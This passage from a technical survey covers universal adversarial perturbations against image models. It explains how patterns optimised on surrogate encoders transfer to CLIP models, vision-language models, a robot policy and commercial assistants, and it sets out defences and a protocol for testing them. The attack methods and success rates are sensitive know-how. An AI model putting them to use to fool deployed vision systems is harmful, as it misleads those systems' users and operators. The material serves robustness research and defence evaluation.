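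Removing any one of the three additions changed the result by two points or less. Each figure is an average over 400 runs, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so these differences could be chance. Another comparison suggests that patches also vary from one optimisation to the next. The robot succeeded on 71.25% of tasks when the phrase loss used only the action words and 75.0% when it used only the direction words, compared with 63.5% with no phrase loss. Using half the list of phrases might weaken the attack, but it seems just as likely that the success rate would vary by several points if the same patch optimisation were repeated.

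Patch size mattered more than any of the losses. The robot completed 79.75% of tasks when the patch covered 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39.0% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%.

### Choosing among many surrogates

If transfer depends on what a surrogate happens to share with the victim, an attacker can hedge by using many surrogates. The usual way is to average the loss over all of them at every step, which becomes expensive. X-Transfer, the method of Huang and colleagues, keeps a pool of CLIP encoders and uses only a few at a time:

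1. Draw a batch of images and add the current pattern.
2. Give each of the $N$ encoders a score and select the $k$ highest.
3. For each selected encoder, compute the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and altered images.
4. Average these similarities, take a signed gradient step that lowers the result, and clip the pattern to 12/255.
5. Update the selected encoders' scores.

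Because the loss compares embeddings only within each encoder, the pool can mix encoders whose embeddings have different lengths.

The scoring rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while paying to try each one. The score for encoder $i$ is

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of its similarities, $n_i$ is how often the method has selected it, and $n$ is the total number of selections. A high $R_i$ means that the pattern hasn't yet fooled this encoder. The second term favours encoders that the method has rarely tried. After 100 selections, an encoder with an average of 0.6 and ten selections scores $0.6+0.96=1.56$, while one with 0.8 and 40 selections scores $0.8+0.48=1.28$, so the first goes next.

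These are the average relative falls in performance on the nine victim encoders:

| Encoders in the pool | Used per step | Classification, eight datasets | ImageNet alone | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

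Most of the gain comes with the first 16 encoders. The next doubling adds 4.4 points on classification and the one after that 2.0.

The variety of encoders in the pool matters more than how they are selected. With 16 encoders, choosing four at random each time reached 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the bandit rule. So about 18 of the 21 points gained over a single surrogate come from variety alone, although Huang and colleagues call the reward the main reason for the method's success. Random selection may do nearly as well partly because the bandit rule doesn't distinguish strongly between encoders. One pass over ImageNet in batches of 1,024 takes about 1,250 steps, or 5,000 selections. An encoder selected an average number of times still has a bonus of about 0.23 at the end, which is large compared with the likely differences in similarity.

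Sampling one encoder per step from a pool of 16 took 0.3 GPU-days and came close to the result of using all 16 at every step, which took 8.0 GPU-days.

The larger pools differ in composition as well as size. Convolutional encoders (ResNet and ConvNeXt) make up half of the smallest pool and about a sixth of the largest. The larger pools also contain encoders more similar to the victims. The pool of 32 adds a SigLIP encoder with the same training data as the SigLIP victim. The pool of 64 adds a very close variant of the EVA02-E victim and encoders from the MetaCLIP series, to which another victim belongs. Five of the nine victims are OpenAI's original CLIP encoders. No encoder in the pools shares their training data, so an average over those five would measure the effect of scaling more cleanly. X-Transfer beat earlier attacks on every victim, so similarity between the pools and the victims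 can't explain its whole advantage.

The pattern also carried over to other images and tasks. Making it on MSCOCO photographs instead of ImageNet lowered the classification result with 16 encoders from 69.2% to 65.4%. For captioning, the table shows the relative fall in CIDEr on MSCOCO for four vision-language models:

| Model | Image encoder | 1 surrogate | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
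| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.1% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 9.4% | 21.0% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 12.3% | 23.2% | 24.6% | 28.6% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 18.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% |

Models with the same type of encoder differ by a factor of about two, so the damage to an encoder doesn't determine the damage to the model built on it. The language model and its connection to the encoder may explain the difference. In the last two rows, image size may also contribute, because the pattern had to be enlarged more for MiniGPT-4 than for BLIP-2. On question answering, increasing the number of encoders from 32 to 64 sometimes weakened the attack.

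Huang and colleagues report that scaling the pool of encoders also works for patterns with a Euclidean penalty and for patches. With patches, classification performance fell by 49.9%, 55.9% and 96.0% for the three pools. But these attacks penalized size instead of fixing a budget, and the researchers lowered the penalty each time they enlarged the pool, so the jump to 96.0% may come more from a bigger patch than from more encoders.

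For targeted patterns, the attacker picks a sentence, and the test adds it to the list of classes. At 12/255, averaged over ten sentences, 75.8% of images matched the chosen sentence best with the pool of 16 and 80.4% with the pool of 64. These success rates are much higher than in 2020, when targeted transfer failed, but this test is easier in one respect because every victim is a CLIP-type model that already compares images with sentences.

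### CLIP as the only surrogate

Xu and colleagues try to fool ordinary classifiers with a pattern optimised against a single CLIP encoder. Their attacker knows the victim's list of classes but doesn't have its weights or training images. For the ImageNet tests, they optimised the pattern on a larger image collection from which they had removed all of ImageNet's classes.

Their loss compares directions of change instead of positions. For an image $x$ with the caption or label $y$, a target class $t$ and another class $k$, let

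$$D_x=E(x+v)-E(x),\qquad D_t=F(t)-F(y),\qquad D_k=F(k)-F(y),$$

where $E$ and $F$ are the image and text encoders. The pattern $v$ minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(D_x,D_t)}}{e^{\cos(D_x,D_t)}+\sum_k e^{\cos(D_x,D_k)}} .$$

Subtracting the clean embedding is supposed to cancel whatever the attacker's photographs share, such as a colour cast, so that the pattern doesn't depend on it.

As published, the softmax has no temperature. With ImageNet's 999 other classes, the fraction can't exceed 0.0073 even if the target's cosine is 1 and all the others are −1. The loss therefore never flattens out. In practice, minimizing it raises the similarity to the target and lowers the average similarity to everything else.

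With the pattern added, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers assigned an average of about 95% or more of images to the target class. On ImageNet, the share depended on the model attacked. The table compares the pattern's targeted success rates with those of CleanSheet, a universal pattern made on several lightweight convolutional networks, and CGNC, a generator that makes a different perturbation for each image.

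| Victim family | Xu and colleagues, CLIP surrogate | CleanSheet, convolutional surrogates | CGNC, ResNet-50 surrogate | CGNC, CLIP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2% | 63.0% | 80.9% | 22.1% |
| VGG | 65.8% | 66.8% | 80.8% | 33.9% |
| MobileNet | 85.1% | 65.2% | 85.0% | 14.3% |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4% | 52.4% | 56.9% | 10.5% |
| DenseNet | 80.1% | 70.4% | 88.4% | 45.3% |
| ViT | 63.4% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 60.7% |
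| Swin | 40.8% | 27.6% | 49.1% | 10.7% |
| Average | 69.7% | 52.9% | 66.9% | 28.2% |

CLIP is a usable surrogate, but most attacks need to be adapted to it. The new method's average is only three points higher than CGNC's with an ImageNet classifier as its surrogate. The new method's main advantages are that it doesn't need a model trained on the victim's data and that it uses the same pattern for every image.

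These rates are for a perturbation budget of 32/255, nearly three times that of X-Transfer. In a study, volunteers judged 32.7% of the altered images abnormal at 32/255, while nearly all the volunteers rated images at 16/255 as normal.

### Convolutional networks, transformers and training methods

The ImageNet table only partly supports the idea that patterns transfer best within a family of architectures. Patterns from convolutional surrogates did much worse on both kinds of transformer, ViT and Swin. But the CLIP surrogate's pattern also worked better on every convolutional family than on either ViT or Swin, even though that surrogate was itself a vision transformer.

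Huang and colleagues saw the same asymmetry among CLIP encoders. Patterns from ResNet encoders did poorly on transformers, while those from transformers also worked on ResNets. Their selection rule, which favours encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled, picked mostly transformers. A tester who can use only one surrogate for an unknown victim should therefore probably choose a transformer.

Training can matter as much as architecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares a supervised ResNet-50 with seven ResNet-50s trained without labels. Under universal perturbations, the supervised network and SwAV, a self-supervised method based on clustering, each lost half of their ImageNet accuracy. MoCoV3, which uses a contrastive loss, lost 38% of its accuracy, the least of the eight.

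The contrastive loss doesn't explain this, because MoCoV1 and MoCoV2 both use it, yet MoCoV1 lost 77% and MoCoV2 lost 39%. MoCoV2 added a nonlinear layer after the encoder during training and used stronger image augmentation. Çağatan and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the extra layer, but the published models don't allow each change to be tested separately.

Neither ResNets nor vision transformers were consistently more robust to UAPs. With the self-supervised method DINO, the ResNet-50 lost 44% and a vision transformer with about four times as many parameters lost 38%. With MoCoV3, a transformer of about the ResNet's size lost 64%, far more than the ResNet. Any claim that transformers are more or less robust to UAPs is therefore incomplete without the training method.

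These losses were measured on single models rather than surrogate-victim pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer. Still, the models most vulnerable to universal perturbations on ImageNet remained the most vulnerable after fine-tuning on new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.12 for input-specific attacks. With only eight models the exact values are uncertain, but weaknesses to universal patterns seem to persist through fine-tuning. That would help to explain why the robot patch still worked on descendants of its surrogate but hardly at all on π0.

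### Commercial models

Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the universal pattern on closed commercial models. It made the model describe an unseen image as the chosen target picture in 61.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini-2.0 and 15.9% with Claude. The CLIP-based attack of Xu and colleagues reached 17.9%, 21.1% and 10.9% in the same test.

An attack counts as successful here if a language model rates the descriptions of the altered image and the target picture as more than 0.3 similar, which is a lenient standard. The average similarity for GPT-4o was 0.27, so the successes would have averaged only 0.44 even if every failure had scored zero. By a stricter measure, GPT-4o's description contained all three of the target's keywords for 9.9% of images and at least one for 52.0%.

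Claude's low rate doesn't show that Claude is robust. The strongest earlier attack made a separate perturbation for each image, and when tested on those same images it succeeded 93.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 18.0% on Claude. Requiring one pattern to work on every image therefore reduced success on Claude only slightly, and the obstacle was transfer from the surrogates to Claude. Claude's vision system may resist perturbations, or it may just have less in common with the surrogates than the other models do. Testers could distinguish these explanations only by optimising a pattern on Claude itself, which requires access that outsiders don't have.

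## Defences and how to test them

The simplest defence is to train the network on images that contain universal patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on VGG-F. They computed ten patterns and fine-tuned the network for five more passes over the training images, adding one of the patterns to each image with 50% probability. A new pattern computed against the fine-tuned network fooled it on 76.2% of unseen images, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. They then repeated the procedure with ten patterns computed for the fine-tuned network, after which a new pattern fooled it on 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring the rate below 76.2%.

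Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that a network trained on a fixed set of patterns overfits to them. Testing with patterns from the same set would have missed this, so testers have to use a pattern optimised against the defended model.

Testing a defence only on patterns made for the undefended classifier can hide an almost complete failure. The perturbation rectifying network of Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2018) is a small network that cleans each image before it reaches the classifier. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, found that it restored most of CaffeNet's accuracy on such patterns. But when they optimised a pattern through both networks together, it fooled the defended classifier on 87% of images, compared with about 90% with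 no defence.

### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues make the pattern change along with the network. If $w$ stands for the weights and $v$ for the pattern, they solve

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert v\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(w,\,x_i+v).$$

Training keeps a single pattern throughout and alternates between two updates for each minibatch:

1. Add the current pattern to the images and update the weights to lower the loss.
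2. Move every pixel of the pattern by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, then clip the pattern to the budget.

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a gradually updated pattern could keep up with the changing weights. This method's large step helps because it can move a pixel from one limit to the other in two updates.

Adversarial training on input-specific perturbations costs more because it starts each image's attack from scratch. With seven attack steps, every minibatch needs eight backward passes through the network, seven for the attack and one for the weights. The universal version needs two. A cheaper variant computes both gradients in the same pass, so it costs about as much as ordinary training. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using new patterns for each trained network:

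| Training | Backward passes per minibatch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a new universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Input-specific, one attack step | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Input-specific, seven attack steps | 8 | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal, alternating updates | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, simultaneous updates | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet. AlexNet's dropped from 56.4% to 49.5%, while its accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%. The variant that needs less compute reached only 28.3% under attack.

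Resistance to universal patterns doesn't imply resistance to input-specific ones. A 20-step input-specific attack cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained with alternating updates to 17.2%. A version that updated the pattern with Adam did almost as well against universal patterns (91.6% accuracy), but its accuracy fell to 2.6% under the input-specific attack.

### Sharing a perturbation among a few images

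Mummadi and colleagues place universal attacks between two other cases. Let $R_{\text{clean}}$ be a model's average loss on clean images, $R_{\text{uni}}$ its loss under the worst single pattern, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ its loss when every image gets its own worst perturbation. Then

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{uni}}\le R_{\text{adv}} .$$

The first inequality holds because the attacker can choose a pattern of zeros, and the second because an input-specific attacker can use the same perturbation on every input. If the clean labels are taken as correct, the three error rates for the linear classifier with four images are 0%, 50% and 75%.

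Ordinary adversarial training lowers $R_{\text{adv}}$, so it trains the network against attacks that no universal pattern can carry out, and this reduces accuracy on clean images. Shared adversarial training instead splits each minibatch into groups and computes one perturbation per group. With groups of two, the four-image example has an error rate of 75% if images 1 and 2 are together and 50% for the other two pairings, an average of 58%. Larger groups bring the training loss closer to $R_{\text{uni}}$. Shared adversarial training takes as long as ordinary adversarial training, 189 seconds per pass on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,118 seconds for fine-tuning on precomputed patterns.

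The researchers scored each network by the smallest budget at which a universal pattern made it misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, groups of 64 raised this budget from 14.9 to 22.7 (on the 0–255 scale) with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 while accuracy fell from 93.3% to 89.9%. At equal accuracy, ordinary adversarial training reached budgets about 5 lower. On 200 ImageNet classes, groups of 32 raised the budget from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

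In an experiment on segmenting street scenes, Mummadi and colleagues found that shared adversarial training protected the network better than ordinary adversarial training against universal perturbations, but worse against input-specific ones. Clean performance was about the same with both. The budget needed for a targeted universal pattern rose from 19.9 to 62.5 with ordinary adversarial training and to 111.7 with shared training. For input-specific perturbations, the budget needed was 11 with ordinary adversarial training and 5.9 with shared training. They explain that an input-specific perturbation can erase edges already in the image, whereas a universal one can only add structure, and shared training mainly teaches the network to resist added structure.

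### Democratic Training and hidden-layer entropy

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start from a measurement inside the network. They turn a layer's activations $a_k$ into probabilities with a softmax and compute the entropy:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

Four units with activations $(1,1,1,1)$ have an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four units. Activations of $(5,1,1,1)$ have an entropy of 0.26, because one unit has nearly all the probability.

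Targeted universal patterns barely changed the entropy in early layers but clearly lowered it in deep ones, where the pattern alone had even lower entropy. In ResNet-50, entropy fell from 7.1 on clean images to 5.6 on altered ones, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 1,200 units to one over about 280. Sun and colleagues conclude that a few features from the pattern dominate the prediction, which agrees with the logit comparisons of Zhang, Benz and colleagues.

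Their defence fine-tunes the network on images with artificially low entropy. For each clean image $x$, it takes gradient steps within the budget to find a version $x'$ that lowers the entropy of a deep layer. It then minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x')+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy with the correct label and $\alpha$ sets the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. The method needs at most 5% of the training images and no universal patterns. It took 19 minutes per network on average.

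Sun and colleagues tested seven networks, each with patterns for eight target classes, using the method of Zhang, Benz and colleagues to make the patterns. The table shows how often the patterns succeeded, excluding images that already belonged to the target class. "Old" patterns come from the undefended network and "new" ones from the repaired network.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, with change | Old patterns, before repair | Old patterns, after | New patterns, after |
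|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 73% (−2) | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70% (−4) | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 69% (−3) | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99% (−2) | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 85% (−1) | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 89% (−1) | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93% (−3) | 93.3% | 3.1% | – |

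The headline fall in success rate, from 79.4% to 2.8%, is for old patterns. New patterns succeeded on 23.6% of images on average, about nine times as often as the old ones on the same six networks. The defence still helps a good deal, but 23.6% is the figure to quote. It may be too low, because the new attack kept the settings chosen for the undefended networks.

Four other attacks (two gradient methods, a generator and a small patch) also had average success rates below 3% after the repair, again with patterns made from the undefended networks. Untargeted patterns were more effective. Their average fooling ratio fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, but it was still 55.9% on VGG-19. These patterns also came from the undefended networks, so new ones made from the repaired networks would probably do more damage.

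Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the entropy and adds a loss term to keep the layer's entropy high, with a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 0.9. On the repaired ResNet-50, this attack succeeded on at most 0.1% of images at every weight. However, it appears to have used only the original network's gradients, because at $\rho=0$ it is the standard attack, which succeeded on 11.5% of images when optimised on the repaired network. If so, an attack that combines the entropy term with the repaired network's gradients remains untested.

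The same experiment casts doubt on the explanation. On the undefended ResNet-50, a pattern with $\rho=0.5$ left the entropy at 7.07, almost the clean value, and still succeeded on 75.9% of images, compared with 76.4% without the entropy term. Low entropy is thus a common side effect of these patterns but isn't necessary for them to work. The measure also depends on the size of the activations. Doubling $(2,1,1,1)$ to $(4,2,2,2)$ lowers the entropy from 1.27 to 0.92, although each unit's share of the total activation stays the same.

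Low-entropy images may simply work well for adversarial training. With the same number of images and attack steps, training on ordinary targeted perturbations left the attack with a 16.7% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, even though the defender knew the target class.

The comparison with two stronger defences is less clear. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and DensePure, which repeatedly denoises the image, kept 81.6% and 80.2% accuracy under attack but lost 11 and 12 points of clean accuracy. These figures are very unlikely to be averages over the same six networks, because clean accuracy would then be about 70%, lower than accuracy under attack. They would fit the CIFAR-10 network alone, where Democratic Training kept 86.0% accuracy under attack and lost three points of clean accuracy.

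### Regenerating the most disturbed features

Borkar and colleagues repair the activations and leave the original weights unchanged. A perturbation that changes each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can change the output of a filter with weights $W_m$ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert W_m\rVert_1$, where $\lVert W_m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the output of a filter with a sum of 3 can change by up to 30, and that of a filter with a sum of 0.5 by up to 5. The filters can therefore be ranked by $\lVert W_m\rVert_1$ without running an attack.

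To check their ranking of the filters, Borkar and colleagues replaced the activations of the top half of the first layer's filters with those from the clean images. GoogLeNet's accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 68%, close to the 70% it reaches on clean images. Clean activations aren't available in a real defence, so small trainable blocks estimate them in up to six layers. Borkar and colleagues trained these blocks on clean and perturbed images, using 2,000 perturbations mixed from 25 originals.

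On old patterns, ResNet-152's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 76.1%, compared with 79% on clean images. Many of the other results use "restoration accuracy", which is the accuracy on a set of images that is half clean and half altered, divided by the accuracy on clean images. This measure makes weak defences look better than they are. CaffeNet with no defence scores 0.60, although its accuracy under attack is 10.9%.

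They also trained the defence further on patterns computed against it, then attacked the defence itself. On CaffeNet, the original loop reached a fooling ratio of 42% after 600 passes, but that loop is a weak optimiser. The result on ResNet-152 is more convincing because it used a stochastic gradient attack through the defence, which left an accuracy of 73.1%.

### Robust CLIP encoders

Most work on making CLIP robust fine-tunes the image encoder on input-specific attacks. TeCoA (Mao and colleagues, 2023) trains the embeddings of attacked images to match the text of their correct class. PMG-AFT adds guidance from the original model, as *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes. FARE (Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) uses no text. With $E_0$ for the original encoder and $E$ for the new one, it minimises

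$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert E(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

averaged over the images, so attacked images should keep their old clean embeddings.

Clean accuracy falls much more than it does for the classifiers above. The table gives accuracy on Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, for encoders fine-tuned at 1/255. The first two columns come from Liu and colleagues and the last from *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025).

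| Model | Clean | Input-specific attack, 1/255 | Input-specific attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 36.8% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.0% | 23.4% | 2.6% |
| FARE | 48.0% | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Closed-loop prompting | 63.6% | 55.4% | – |

When TeCoA was fine-tuned at 4/255 instead, its accuracy under the stronger attack rose to only 3.9% and its clean accuracy fell to 27.8%. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that TeCoA generalises poorly to tasks outside its fine-tuning data and harms vision-language models built on the encoder, while FARE harms them only slightly.

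The last row is Liu and colleagues' defence, which keeps both encoders fixed and trains small networks to produce prompts, extra input vectors for each encoder. It uses the text embeddings to produce the image prompts, then uses the resulting image features to adjust the text prompt. It combines the predictions for 32 random variations of the image. Liu and colleagues rightly attacked the whole pipeline, but used only ten steps in the main comparison. Random variations make gradients noisy, so a stronger test would average the gradient over many draws and take more steps.

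The comparison may also favour their method. They say all the trained models used ImageNet, but the fine-tuned encoders' clean scores on Flowers102 are within 0.1 points of those in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, which used the smaller Tiny ImageNet. If these are the same encoders, the new method had better training data.

None of these tests used universal patterns, but Huang and colleagues ran their transferred patterns on FARE and TeCoA encoders fine-tuned at 2/255. Patterns at 12/255 reduced classification performance by a relative average of 13.4% on FARE and 6.6% on TeCoA. Patterns with a Euclidean penalty reduced it by 58.3% and 27.0%, and patches reduced it by about 96% on both. Fine-tuning against small per-pixel changes evidently gives little protection against other kinds of perturbation. The low figures at 12/255 are only lower limits, because nobody optimised these patterns on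 the robust encoders.

The relative fall can also obscure how much accuracy is lost because of the defence itself. An encoder whose accuracy drops from 40% to 37% under attack has a smaller relative fall than one that drops from 65% to 55%, but it is less accurate both with and without the attack.

### When the attack only failed to optimise

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 100 provides no defence against universal perturbations. The highest logit stays the highest, so no image's label changes and every perturbation works exactly as well as before.

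A tester might still report a fooling ratio of 0%, because multiplying the logits by 100 can make the gradient vanish. Suppose there are two classes and the logit of an image's current label leads by 5. With cross-entropy on the current label, the image's gradient has a weight of $1-p\approx0.0067$. After the multiplication, the lead is 500 and the weight is about $e^{-500}$, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. If every image has a lead this large, the average gradient is zero, and a pattern that starts at zero never changes.

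Several checks would expose the mistake. A pattern computed earlier on the undefended model still fools the classifier. A clamped loss on the logits and a cosine loss on the features both have usable gradients. The failed attack also has no effect at a budget of 255, where a pattern could hide the whole image.

Shafahi and colleagues compared optimisers and found that the same undefended network kept 29 percentage points more accuracy when attacked with plain gradient ascent than with Adam. A tester who used Adam before adding a defence and plain gradient ascent afterwards would credit the defence with that difference even if it did nothing.

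The attack that works best before a defence may not work best after it. On Sun and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50, the method of Zhang, Benz and colleagues succeeded on 71.4% of images, a stochastic gradient attack on 59.4% and the generator GAP on 51.2%. New patterns made for the repaired network succeeded on 11.5%, 16.5% and 1.1% respectively, so a test with GAP alone would have made the network seem almost immune.

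Irregular results can also be a sign that a test overestimates robustness. Mummadi and colleagues trained one series of CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 18, 22 and 26, and the smallest successful universal patterns the attack found had sizes of 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8, respectively. The network trained with a budget of 22 may be more robust than the other two, but it is at least as likely that the attack missed a smaller pattern.

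### A test protocol

1. Record the clean accuracy of the original and defended models on the same images, including datasets that the defence didn't train on.
2. Test old patterns from the undefended model and from other undefended surrogates. For CLIP-type models, Huang and colleagues provide a ready-made collection, X-TransferBench.
3. Optimise new patterns on the defended model, with several random starts. Start one run from the best transferred pattern, so that the new attack begins at least as strong as the old one.
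4. Use several objectives: cross-entropy, a clamped logit loss, a cosine loss on features, and one that targets whatever the defence relies on, such as entropy. Include a strong optimiser such as the DM-UAP method of Zhang and colleagues, and retune the step size for the defended model.
5. Send gradients through every part of the defence. If it makes random choices, average over them. If a step has no useful gradient, replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but score the pattern on the real defence.
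6. Repeat the attack at several budgets. Success should rise with the budget and become nearly complete at very large ones. Then test other norms and patches, and report these separately if the defence doesn't claim to cover them.
7. Run an input-specific attack at the same budget. By the inequality above, the best such attack does at least as much damage as any universal pattern. If it does less in the test, it hasn't converged.
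8. Measure features before and after the defence, with old patterns, new patterns and the usual controls. Don't rely on CKA alone, since it misses a shift common to all images.
9. Report the strongest attack for each model, with the number of steps and restarts, alongside the average over attacks.

In step 8, the relative distance is more informative than the raw drift. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's image encoder much less sensitive to small pixel changes of any kind. A small raw drift under a universal pattern may therefore mean that the encoder is insensitive only to the pattern, or that it is also insensitive to details it needs to tell images apart.
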